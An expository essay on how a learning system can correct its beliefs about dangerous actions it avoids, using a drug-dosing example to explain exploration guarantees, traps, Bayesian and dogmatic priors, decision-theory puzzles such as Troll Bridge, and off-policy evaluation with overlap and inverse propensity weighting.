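# Correcting a learner's beliefs about dangerous actions without trying them

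## The problem and a running example

A learning system usually finds out what an action does by taking it and recording the result. Learning theorists call acting to gain information *exploration*, and many of their guarantees require it. A *dangerous action* is one that may cause irreparable harm, such as giving a large dose of a drug or having a surgical robot try an unfamiliar manoeuvre, so nobody may take it just to see what happens. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses the word *catastrophe* for harm that no later good performance can make up for. The paper points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes such harm cannot occur, because an algorithm that can always recover can try everything.

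A learner that wrongly believes an action is catastrophic will avoid it, and so gets no results that could correct the belief. Belief here means only the estimate that the learner acts on, whether the learner is a person or a program. If the belief is right, avoiding the action is correct, but the learner can't tell from its own experience whether it is right, because it avoids the action in both cases.

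### How avoidance protects a belief

A learner that overrates an option tries it again and finds out, but one that underrates it stays away and doesn't. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that this asymmetry, known as the hot stove effect, appears even when the learner only samples the disliked option less. In one example, the payoffs vary around a true mean of zero with a standard deviation of one. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative, and finally averages all the samples. The mean of these final averages is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of them are negative, even though the learner calculates them correctly. The bias arises because ten new samples dilute a lucky start much more than one new sample dilutes an unlucky start. In this model the bias shrinks with further sampling, but a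 learner that avoids the option completely takes no further samples that could correct it.

Psychotherapists see the same thing in anxious patients. In *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018) describe a woman they call Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone in them dressed very well and that people would mock her looks. As part of her therapy, she spent an hour out of sight outside one, writing down what the customers wore. Most wore casual clothes and came to no harm, and she said this gave her the courage to start going in. She had corrected the belief before taking the action she feared. Moutoussis and colleagues caution that avoidance can sustain a false belief but does not explain how it developed.

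Medicine has a case with higher stakes. In the early 1970s doctors believed that beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and weaken its contractions, should not be given to patients with heart failure. *Finn Waagstein and the paradigm shift in the treatment of heart failure* (Lorenz and Ravens, 2025) recounts how the Swedish cardiologist came to doubt this. In isolated rat hearts, blocking an artery had caused a massive release of stress hormones, and Waagstein reasoned that a drug against those hormones might protect the heart. He did eventually take the dangerous action, but on a patient with severe heart disease whom nothing else was helping. One night he gave this patient small, repeated doses. The heart rate fell from 120 to 70, and the fluid in the lungs began to clear within minutes. When he and his colleagues published seven improved cases of chronic heart failure, critics called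 them insane, and the drugs took two decades to become standard treatment. The review *Landmark clinical trials shaping contemporary guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure* reports that in meta-analyses, beta-blockers reduce deaths by a relative 30 to 35 per cent among patients whose hearts pump weakly. One beta-blocker, bucindolol, showed no significant benefit, so the old belief was not entirely wrong.

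### The dosing example

A system chooses drug doses for patients with the same illness, and the outcome that matters is the chance of recovery. Doctors have given doses 0, 1 and 2 to so many patients that chance variation in the average recovery rates is negligible. Nobody has received dose 4. The system believes the chance of recovery at dose 4 is 0.10, and it treats the dose as dangerous because treating later patients better doesn't help a patient the drug has poisoned. The last two columns of the table describe two ways the world might be.

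| Dose | Mean recovery in the records | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | no data | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. The system's current policy is to give everyone dose 2. A *potential outcome* is the result a patient would have under a given dose, whether or not the patient gets that dose. Each patient has a potential outcome for every dose, but the records contain only the one for the dose the patient got. We assume for now that the patients on different doses were alike, so the averages in the table differ only because of the doses.

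*Regret* is the shortfall of a learner's results against those of a reference policy, often the best one. In World B, a system that keeps to dose 2 has a regret of 0.22 per patient, or 220 missed recoveries per thousand patients. In World A it has no regret, but each patient given dose 4 would add 0.58. Regret does not separate a disappointing result from a disastrous one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore compares performance with a baseline, the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent. If patients would otherwise get dose 0, dose 2 beats the baseline by 0.18 in either world, even though it misses recoveries in World B, while dose 4 in World A falls 0.40 below it. Under the paper's definition, falling below the baseline is not enough for a catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase does that too. How catastrophic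 performance is depends on how far it drops towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

A *trap* is a situation that a learner can enter but not leave, and in which it can get little reward. Death is the most obvious trap for a single patient.

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy, the logging policy, to estimate how well another, the target policy, would do. For example, a target policy might give dose 4 to one patient in ten at random and dose 2 to the others. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) splits the value of such a policy into a part that the data determine and a part that they do not. Here the data determine the contribution from dose 2, which is 0.9 × 0.68 = 0.612. The contribution from dose 4 is a tenth of an unknown number, because the data do not cover that dose. This gap violates the condition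 that statisticians call overlap.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose the system never gives dose 4. Then every patient gets a dose at which Worlds A and B agree, so the results have the same probabilities in both. Any method of estimating from the records must give the same estimate when the records are the same, so it reaches the same conclusion about dose 4 in both worlds and is wrong in at least one of them. This is an *indistinguishability argument*, and it holds even with an unlimited number of patients.

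Using Bayes' rule does not solve this problem. Suppose the system gives World B one chance in a hundred, which makes its expected recovery at dose 4 0.108, slightly above 0.10. Each recovery at dose 2 multiplies the odds between the worlds by 0.68/0.68, and each failure multiplies them by 0.32/0.32. Both ratios equal one, so after a million patients at dose 2 the odds are still 99 to 1 for World A. A single recovery at dose 4 would cut them to 11 to 1, and three in a row would raise the probability of World B to about 88 per cent.

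These figures would be a good reason to test an ordinary action. Testing on three patients would lose 1.74 expected recoveries in World A, but with two thousand patients still to come, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of gaining 0.22 on each of them outweighs that loss. The definition of a dangerous action, however, forbids accepting the harm to the three patients in exchange for the possible gain.

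Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a general version for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives every computable environment a prior probability and then maximises expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct an environment that behaves just as the agent expects while it follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever, which they call hell, once it departs. A prior that puts heavy weight on this environment keeps the agent on the policy. The weight never falls, because following the policy produces the same observations whether or not departing leads to hell. The agent departs only if the reward it expects from the policy becomes so low that it has little to lose, much like Waagstein's patient. Leike and Hutter chose this prior to be bad, and how close real learners come to it is a separate question. *Embedded Universal Predictive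 Intelligence* (2025) extends the result to agents that treat their own choices as evidence about the world. Such an agent can take deviating as a sign that it lives in a low-reward universe. The paper lists how to escape such beliefs through safe exploration as an open problem.

Ordinary agents can get stuck this way too. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study greedy learners, which always take the action that looks best at the moment. If World B is the truth, they call World A a *decoy* because it agrees with the truth about dose 2 and ranks dose 2 first. They prove that where a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with a single trial of every action has some chance, possibly a very small one, of settling permanently on the action that the decoy ranks first. Game theorists call a similar situation among several players a self-confirming equilibrium,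 in which everyone's conjectures fit the feedback they get but may still be false. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that wrong conjectures can persist more easily when feedback is less informative.

In statistics, a quantity is *identified* if the available kind of data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, distinguish identification, which concerns what one can learn from data, even in unlimited amounts, from estimation, which concerns how to learn it. Recovery at dose 4 is not identified, because the two worlds produce the same data but differ in recovery at that dose. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) uses the same method to show that a causal effect is not identified, by finding two models that produce the same distribution of data but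 disagree about the effect.

Choosing between the worlds requires either an assumption that excludes one of them or evidence from a different source, with results that would differ between them. For example, if doctors knew that one of the four doses in the table cures at least 80 per cent of patients, World A would be impossible, and the records on the other three doses would point to dose 4. Susie's hour outside the coffee shop and the rat hearts both provided evidence from a different source, but each also required an assumption, so that findings about strangers could be applied to Susie and findings about rats to people.

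### Changing a belief, getting it right and choosing well

Three questions about the system's belief are easy to confuse. One is whether the belief can change at all. It can if the system assigns some probability to other values and receives evidence that is more likely under some of them than under others. Suppose data on a related drug raise the estimate for dose 4 from 0.10 to 0.45. Even after this large correction, the system keeps giving dose 2, because 0.45 is still less than 0.68.

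The question of identification is whether anyone can make the belief exactly right, which is a far stronger requirement. The assumption that some dose cures at least 80 per cent does not meet it, because it narrows dose 4's cure rate only to between 0.80 and 1. But it does answer the remaining question, whether the system can learn enough to choose well. The system can, because every value in that range is above 0.68.

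Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, make this last distinction precise. Estimating an effect requires an accurate number, while choosing a treatment only requires knowing which side of a threshold the number is on. Suppose the true value for dose 4 were 0.75. An estimate of 0.99 would be off by 0.24 and still lead to the right dose. An estimate of 0.66 would be off by only 0.09 but lead to the wrong one, at a regret of 0.07 per patient. Their examples come from advertising and customer retention. Good data on both options can be expensive or impractical to get in business too, but a wrong decision there loses only a sale or a customer. Their tolerance for inaccurate estimates therefore doesn't apply to dose 4 without adjustment, because an error that crosses the threshold is much worse in one direction than in the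 other.

Even exact knowledge of an effect can also leave a choice open. Fernández-Loría and Provost observe that a promotion does not always make the most money on the customers whose purchases respond most to it. Similarly, knowing that the recovery rate at dose 4 is exactly 0.70 would not settle the choice of dose if the dose left some of those who recovered with lasting damage. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers public policy, where data and credible assumptions often leave several theories possible however large the sample. Scientists commonly pick one, perhaps the simplest. Manski argues that a decision maker can instead work out the range of outcomes these theories allow and choose by a criterion designed for such ranges.

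With no outside evidence and no assumptions, a learner can't guarantee anything. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. The dosing system is better off because it can stay at dose 2, and in World B this caution leads to regret but not catastrophe. According to the survey by Plaut and colleagues, researchers who want guarantees assume that every error is recoverable, that the learner already knows enough to avoid catastrophe, or that it can ask for help. The first assumption doesn't hold when an action is dangerous.

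Correcting the system's belief about dose 4 starts with checking whether that belief can still change, since no evidence shifts a probability of exactly zero. The next step is to look for existing data, because another hospital may have given dose 4 to similar patients. If none has, the results at doses 0, 1 and 2, together with laboratory findings and other indirect evidence, may determine the effect of dose 4 under suitable assumptions, or at least bound it under weaker ones. Treatments that run over many steps need the same analysis for whole sequences of doses. Someone then has to choose a dose, and the bounds may already be enough for that. If they are not, new evidence has to be gathered safely, by trying doses slightly above 2, asking an experienced physician, or using hypothetical cases, forecasts and simulated patients.

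## Finding out whether the belief can still change

The dosing system's belief about dose 4 can change only if the system observes something that is more likely under one view of dose 4 than under another, and results at dose 2 are equally likely under both. One remedy is to make the system give dose 4 occasionally, whatever it believes. Many guarantees in learning theory have such an *exploration requirement*, meaning that they hold only for a learner that keeps trying actions it believes to be inferior. This keeps the learner's beliefs open to correction, but it also means poisoning patients if World A is true, so it matters how much exploration the guarantees require.

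### What the guarantees demand

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment except that a computer program could generate it. At each step, the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy is the average future reward expected from it, with later rewards counting for less. If a recovery earns a reward of 1 and any other outcome earns 0, always giving dose 2 has a value of 0.68.

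Let Vₜ be the value of the agent's policy at step t, and V*ₜ the best value any policy could still attain from there. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap V*ₜ − Vₜ goes to zero in every environment that a program could generate. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of steps they take up goes to zero.

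Suppose World A is the true one, and the system gives dose 4 to patients 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and dose 2 to everyone else. Twenty of the first million patients then get dose 4. This schedule meets the weak standard, because the share of patients on dose 4 keeps falling. It fails the strong one, because the gap reopens by the same amount whenever a patient is due to get dose 4. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses such a schedule to show that total regret can grow very slowly even though the gap keeps reopening.

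Randomness avoids this problem. If patient number n receives dose 4 with probability 1/n, the gap goes to zero, since the millionth patient has only a one-in-a-million chance of receiving it. About 14 of the first million patients get dose 4, and because the probabilities 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, the system is certain to give it infinitely many times if patients keep arriving.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that a deterministic agent can't be strongly optimal in every environment. In their example, "up" gives a reward of one half and "down" gives nothing, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". If the agent is deterministic, there is a second environment that looks the same to it but where a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever, and the agent never discovers this. Leike stresses that the impossibility holds only for deterministic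 policies, and proves that a randomised method called *Thompson sampling* eventually becomes optimal on average.

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one of the possible environments at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Suppose the dosing system considers only Worlds A and B, gives World B a 1 in 100 chance, and makes a new draw for each patient. Results at dose 2 don't change the odds, so the system is certain to draw World B eventually, after 100 patients on average, and it then gives that patient dose 4. If the patient does not recover, the odds against World B rise from 99 to 1 to 891 to 1, and the average wait for the next trial becomes 892 patients. A second failure raises the average wait to 8,020 patients, and further failures make the trials rarer still but never end them.

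Neither standard protects the agent from traps, because both measure the gap from wherever the agent is. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there.

### Why trying everything ends in disaster

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that every strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying things forever. Under their "Try Everything" lemma, if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, then with probability one the agent will infinitely often start from such a situation and carry out any given behaviour that a program could specify.

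The lemma needs one assumption, that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Both dosing worlds satisfy it, because the best attainable value is 0.68 in World A and 0.90 in World B.

The proof compares two environments that the system cannot tell apart. Suppose World A is the truth, and the system gives dose 4 to twenty patients and then never again. Imagine another environment that matches World A exactly until a twenty-first patient gets dose 4, after which every patient recovers whatever the dose. This is medically absurd, but a program could generate it, so the guarantee has to cover it. Since the system never gives dose 4 to a twenty-first patient, the records have the same probabilities in both environments, and the system behaves the same way in both. In the imagined environment, another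 trial of dose 4 is worth 1, but the system keeps giving dose 2, which is worth 0.68. The gap of 0.32 remains for every later patient, so the system is not asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the assumption that it was. The same argument works for any other number of trials, so the system can never stop trying dose 4.

The argument extends to longer behaviours one step at a time. If the agent carries out the first two steps of a three-step behaviour infinitely often but completes the third only finitely often, then it is one step away from an imagined paradise infinitely often, and the same contradiction arises. Long behaviours matter because some rewards appear only after several unrewarded steps, like the benefit of a treatment that works only as a full course. Leike gives an example in which an agent must therefore keep exploring for as many consecutive steps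 as it looks ahead. The lemma for weakly optimal agents is almost the same, but it covers only situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

Cohen and colleagues use the lemma to show that, with probability one, any event the agent could bring about, such as its own destruction, either happens or stops being accessible. They call an event accessible if situations keep recurring in which some behaviour would cause it with at least a fixed probability ε, within a fixed number of steps. If an event stays accessible, the lemma implies that the agent carries out this behaviour infinitely often. The chance that N separate attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. With ε = 0.01, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is less than 0.7 per cent.

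Cohen and colleagues call it *incapacitation* when destruction becomes inaccessible to an agent. An advanced agent in the real world that has no way left to destroy itself has lost much of its normal capacity to act, although a chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing. For the dosing system, suppose the event is dose 4 killing a patient. If dose 4 has any fixed chance of doing so, a system that meets either standard will eventually kill someone, unless something puts the dose out of its reach. A pharmacy could do that by refusing to dispense dose 4, and refusing would harm nobody in World A.

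How much this should worry a designer depends on which environments the guarantee has to cover. The proof relies on the agent treating every computable environment as possible, including one in which the twenty-first overdose cures everybody. If only Worlds A and B were known to be possible, and being right 99 per cent of the time were good enough, the system could give dose 4 to five patients and decide which world it was in by whether most of them recovered. But in World A an average of 4.5 of those five patients would fail to recover, compared with 1.6 at dose 2. Narrowing the possibilities and accepting a small risk of error reduce the number of dangerous trials from infinity to five, which is still too many if the dose may not be given just to see what happens. Cohen and colleagues respond by giving up asymptotic optimality and proposing an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

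### Agents that stop trying

A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward is not required to explore. It experiments when it expects the information to gain it more reward than the experiment loses. Cohen and colleagues work through an example in which such an agent has good reason to experiment at first and to stop later.

The agent chooses between two actions. The safe one always pays one half. The uncertain one pays 0 until some unknown time i and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the possibility that the change never comes, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each time i, which makes 1/4 for time 0. Each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. If the agent always takes the safe action, the value is 0.5. If it tries the uncertain action once at the start, it has a one-in-four chance of finding a reward of 1 that lasts forever. Otherwise it loses one step and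 returns to the safe action. The value of trying is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should experiment.

Suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at time 100 and gets 0. This rules out every change at or before time 100, and the probability that no change will ever come rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying the uncertain action. After that it sees only the safe action's reward, which is the same under every hypothesis, so its belief stays at 102/103. If the change comes at time 150, the agent never learns of it and earns half of what it could from then on.

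Laurent Orseau called this the "good enough effect". As Leike recounts, Orseau proved that for every Bayes-optimal agent there is some computable environment in which it stops exploring too early and its value stays one half below the best attainable. Cohen and colleagues think stopping is reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

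The agent in that example had at least tried the uncertain action. The *dogmatic prior* of Leike and Hutter can keep an agent from ever departing from a chosen policy, because it puts heavy weight on an environment ν in which departing leads to hell. Leike and Hutter give ν the weight 1/2 and give ξ, an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, the weight ε/2. The share of ν in the total is therefore 1/(1 + ε), or about 95 per cent when ε = 0.05.

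This share stays the same while the agent follows the policy. Departing from the policy is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its overall value is at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. The agent therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.05 from it. A dosing system with this prior and a policy of always giving dose 2 would keep giving that dose until the recovery it expected fell to 5 per cent or less.

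Leike shows how badly this can turn out even in a simple task, where an agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct prediction. A dogmatic prior can tie the agent to a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it.

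The online essay *Musings on Exploration*, a self-described polemic, argues that false fears of this kind will be rare outside proofs. One reason it gives is that a trap triggered by only one action requires an extra law of nature, which makes it less probable under a prior that favours simple explanations. The other is that most real traps leave evidence elsewhere. For example, small-scale tests and models show that firing a nuclear arsenal would be dangerous without anyone having to fire one. A commenter replied that some simple hypotheses predict well until a critical moment and then change, which leaves no earlier evidence to go on.

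The argument from simplicity doesn't help much with dose 4. Many drugs help up to some dose and harm above it, so toxicity could begin between dose 2 and dose 4 without any extra law of nature. The argument from evidence elsewhere is more promising, but it depends on someone looking for that evidence.

Leike shows that even if a Bayesian agent doesn't explore, its estimate of a policy's value converges to the truth while it follows that policy. The dosing system will therefore be right about dose 2, but it has no such guarantee for the doses it does not give.

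### Heaven or Hell

The "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues illustrates the trouble with both exploring and not exploring. In Leike's version, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and two possible environments differ only in which action is which.

After m steps, the agent's regret is m if it chose the wrong action and zero if it chose the right one. Randomising doesn't help. If the agent picks the first action with probability p, its expected regret is pm in one environment and (1 − p)m in the other, and at least one of these is m/2 or more. So no algorithm can guarantee *sublinear regret*, meaning that regret per step goes to zero.

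Asymptotic optimality is a far weaker requirement than sublinear regret. Every agent meets it here, because no choice after the first step matters. Researchers already knew that agents with sublinear regret in trap-free environments fall into traps when there are any. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more serious because an agent is doomed even if it meets only the weaker requirement.

Leike proves that an agent whose gap closes on average also has sublinear regret if the environment is *recoverable* and the agent's discounting of the future meets mild conditions. Roughly, an environment is recoverable if an agent that follows the worst possible policy for t steps and then switches to the best one loses less and less of the attainable value as t grows.

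Formally, the dosing system's environment is recoverable, because each new patient has the same chances of recovery whatever happened to earlier patients. The calculation treats each patient poisoned in World A as a loss of 0.58 that good results on later patients can outweigh. For the patient, however, the harm from a wrong dose may be permanent. A guarantee that assumes recoverability can therefore be mathematically correct for the system without protecting the people it treats. A designer has to decide whose losses count as recoverable before relying on such a guarantee.

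### Exploration in decision theory

Decision theorists ran into the same problem with agents that reason about their own choices. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a given program will do. Simulated traders bet on the statements, and the market prices serve as the probabilities.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that uses such a market to choose between a payoff of 5 and a payoff of 10. The agent looks up the market's expected payoff for each option, conditional on taking it. Suppose one trader owns most of the wealth and bets that taking the 10 would turn out badly. The bet makes the 10 look bad, so the agent takes the 5. Because the bet was conditional on the agent taking the 10, the trader gets the stake back and can make the same bet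 in the next round. As long as the agent keeps taking the 5, the trader loses no money on the false belief, and the market never corrects it.

Designers therefore add an exploration step. In one version, the agent takes every action with some small probability ε, so the bad bets are eventually settled and the agent converges to taking the 10 in all but a fraction ε of the rounds. In another, the agent takes an action whenever it becomes sufficiently sure that it won't. The reason for the second rule is that the agent estimates what follows from an action by dividing by the probability of taking it, and *Musings on Exploration* explains that a small probability magnifies any error in the estimate. At a probability of 0.001, for instance, a small error grows a thousandfold. The exploration step stops the probability from getting that close to zero.

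Garrabrant objects that taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. He considers it a larger problem that the agent can now take the same action either by choice or because the exploration step fired, and that the results may differ. Suppose the agent gets a reward for taking the 10 and a much bigger one for being predicted to take the 5. The exploration step is random, so it doesn't affect the prediction. Whatever the prediction is, taking the 10 gives a slightly higher reward in every experiment. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 almost always and misses the bigger reward.

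The essay *Predictable Exploration* describes a general problem: an agent learns from random trials what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a rule. In medicine, for example, if dose 4 were safe only when a nurse was present and expecting it, giving it at random would make it look deadly, and the system would wrongly conclude that a workable treatment was catastrophic.

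Troll Bridge is a problem designed to exploit this weakness. An agent receives a payoff of 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge or 1 for crossing, but a troll blows up the bridge, reducing the payoff to 0, exactly when the agent crosses because of its exploration step. An agent that starts with a low opinion of crossing will cross only to explore. The bridge explodes each time, so the agent keeps collecting evidence that confirms its wrong belief. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, an essay on how agents should reason about actions they do not take, an ordinary reinforcement learner that starts with a high opinion of crossing avoids this problem because it crosses by choice and gets across.

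*Musings on Exploration* considers the problem unfair, because the troll removes what makes randomised experiments informative, and similar trolls could defeat most known exploration methods. The essay still opposes exploration steps, arguing that exploring forever guarantees catastrophe in a world with irreversible traps. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* agrees that a forced explorer would eventually press a button that destroys the world. It recommends that agents explore only when they expect the information to be worth the risk, and accepts a weaker learning guarantee in return. The hope is to prove that such an agent explores everything except the actions it thinks too risky. Such a proof would not help with dose 4, which the system avoids because it thinks the dose is too risky.

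*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a more selective requirement. For each decision in a sequence, an agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it has tested the hypothesis infinitely often and the rewards have fallen short of the predictions by an ever-growing total.

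In their construction, hypotheses bid for control in an auction. The highest bidder pays its bid and collects the reward, and no hypothesis can bid more than it owns. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even a discredited one can eventually afford another test. In World A, a hypothesis that promises 0.90 from dose 4 has to outbid 0.68 and gets back 0.10 on average, so each test costs it at least 0.58. Under the example allowance given by Oesterheld and colleagues, the first hypothesis on the list receives about 14.4 in the first million rounds. That pays for at most about 25 tests, roughly as many as the doubling schedule and the 1/n rule produce, and the number of tests again grows without limit.

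In return, the agent gets at least as much on average, in the long run, as any option that it can efficiently identify and show to yield a certain amount. It also learns to value random payoffs at their mean. An agent that refused to test dose 4 would lose only part of this. It could still secure 0.68 by considering only hypotheses about doses 0, 1 and 2, because a hypothesis that recommends dose 2 and promises 0.68 delivers that on average. But it couldn't be sure that it wasn't rejecting a hypothesis that would have delivered 0.90.

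By design, the theory values each choice only by its reward in that round, leaving out any effects on later decisions. A fatal test therefore counts as one low reward, and a designer can't use the theory to decide whether dose 4 is worth testing.

### Learning about avoided options from others

Susie, the patient who avoided coffee shops, corrected her belief by watching other people. Information from others can correct mistaken beliefs that keep a learner from trying something again. Suppose a diner tries forty restaurants, half of them good. Four of the good ones serve her a bad first meal, and four of the bad ones serve her a good one. She goes back only where the first meal was good, so she soon finds out about the four bad restaurants but goes on believing that the four good ones are bad. If a friend who eats everywhere tells her about the meals, she can correct those four beliefs too,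 without eating at those restaurants again.

### Signs that a belief is stuck

The simplest way to test whether the dosing system's belief can still change, without giving anyone dose 4, is to feed invented records to a copy of the system. If the copy starts by giving World B a 1 per cent probability, three recoveries in a row at dose 4 should raise that to about 88 per cent. If the copy's estimate of the chance of recovery is still 0.10 after a long run of invented successes, the system gives the alternatives zero probability, and real evidence would not change its estimate either. The remedy is to change the system's starting assumptions. If the estimate does change, the system can still learn and lacks only the evidence.

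The log of past actions shows how often the system has tried dose 4, when it last did so and why. If it has never tried the dose, its belief comes entirely from its starting assumptions or from outside information. If it tried the dose long ago and stopped, like the agent that gave up at time 100, its belief was once based on evidence, but conditions may have changed since. Trials that happened only through random exploration, or only in emergencies, as with Waagstein's patient, may provide little evidence about routine use.

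Another test is to lower the recovery rate at dose 2 in a simulation and watch when the system switches. A system that compares the doses by recovery rate will switch to dose 1 as soon as its estimate for dose 2 drops below 0.60. If it stays with dose 2 at a recovery rate of 0.30, when the records show that dose 1 would do twice as well, then its choice is driven by a belief that departing from its policy is dangerous, as with the dogmatic prior.

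In the most informative check, the practitioner runs two copies of the system through the real records without letting either choose a dose. One copy starts with odds of 99 to 1 for World A, and the other with the same odds for World B. If their beliefs about dose 4 still differ as much as they did at the start, the records contain no information about that dose, and the system is reporting the estimate it began with. That estimate may still be correct, since a system that rightly avoids dose 4 gives the same result. But treating more patients at dose 2 won't bring the two copies' beliefs closer together, so the evidence has to come from another source.

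## Checking whether existing data cover the action

The safest way to learn about dose 4 would be to study records of someone else giving it, because those patients have already run the risk. Nobody has given the dose in the running example, but suppose for now that we find a second hospital that has. At both hospitals, half the patients have a mild form of the illness and half a severe form. On dose 2, 80 per cent of the mild patients and 56 per cent of the severe ones recover, so the overall recovery rate is 68 per cent. World B is the true one, and the second hospital gave dose 4 to 600 of its 10,000 patients and dose 2 to the rest.

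| Group | Patients | Given dose 4 | Recovered on dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 95 (95%) |
| Severe | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 425 (85%) |

Of the 600 patients on dose 4, 520 recovered, or 87 per cent. If every patient had received dose 4, 90 per cent would have recovered. The observed rate is lower because the hospital gave dose 4 mostly to severely ill patients. An analyst can correct for this only because some patients in each severity group received the dose.

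### Where overlap enters the proof

Let X stand for what the records contain about a patient before treatment, A for the dose given, Y for the outcome, and Y(a) for the potential outcome under dose a. *Overlap*, also called positivity, requires that

P(A = a | X = x) ≥ ε > 0 for every x that occurs among the patients.

Statisticians call this probability the *propensity score*. For dose 4 at the second hospital, it is 0.02 for mild patients and 0.10 for severe ones. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, show where the condition enters the proof that the data identify an average outcome. Applied to dose 4, with E standing for an average, the proof runs:

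E[Y(4)] = Σₓ P(X = x) · E[Y(4) | X = x]

= Σₓ P(X = x) · E[Y(4) | A = 4, X = x]

= Σₓ P(X = x) · E[Y | A = 4, X = x]

The top line splits the average by group, which is always legitimate. The middle line replaces all the patients in a group with those who got dose 4. This requires *no unmeasured confounding*, meaning that within each group, who got the dose was unrelated to how they would have fared on it. It also requires overlap, because if no mild patient could get dose 4, the average over mild patients who got it is undefined. The bottom line replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one. This assumes *consistency*, meaning that a patient who received dose 4 had the outcome that Y(4) refers to. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, explain that consistency rules out multiple versions of a treatment and effects of one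 patient's treatment on another. With the numbers in the table, the bottom line gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.90.

Overlap alone is not enough. Suppose the second hospital gave dose 4 only to patients who were close to death and did not record how sick they were. If one in ten of them recovered, the records would show a recovery rate of 0.10, exactly what the system already believes, even though World B is true. More records of the same kind would not help, because unmeasured confounding can leave an effect unidentified even with infinite data (Taufiq, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*). But overlap is the only one of the three assumptions that researchers can check directly against the data, according to *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, a study of churchgoing and well-being.

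### Weighting by inverse probability

Weighting each patient on dose 4 by one divided by the propensity score also corrects the raw average. A mild patient, who had a 2 per cent chance of getting the dose, then counts as 50 mild patients, and a severe patient, who had a 10 per cent chance, counts as 10 severe patients. The weighted number of recoveries is 95 × 50 + 425 × 10 = 9,000 out of 10,000, or 0.90 again.

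To see why this works, write p(x) for the propensity score. A group contributes to the weighted average in proportion to how many of its patients got the dose, which is p(x), and the weight divides this by p(x):

Σₓ P(X = x) · p(x) · E[Y | A = 4, X = x] / p(x).

The two factors cancel, leaving the last line of the proof. If the target policy gives dose 4 only some of the time, the weight is its probability of giving that dose divided by the logging policy's. For a target policy that gives dose 4 to one patient in ten, the weights are 0.10/0.02 = 5 for mild patients and 0.10/0.10 = 1 for severe ones.

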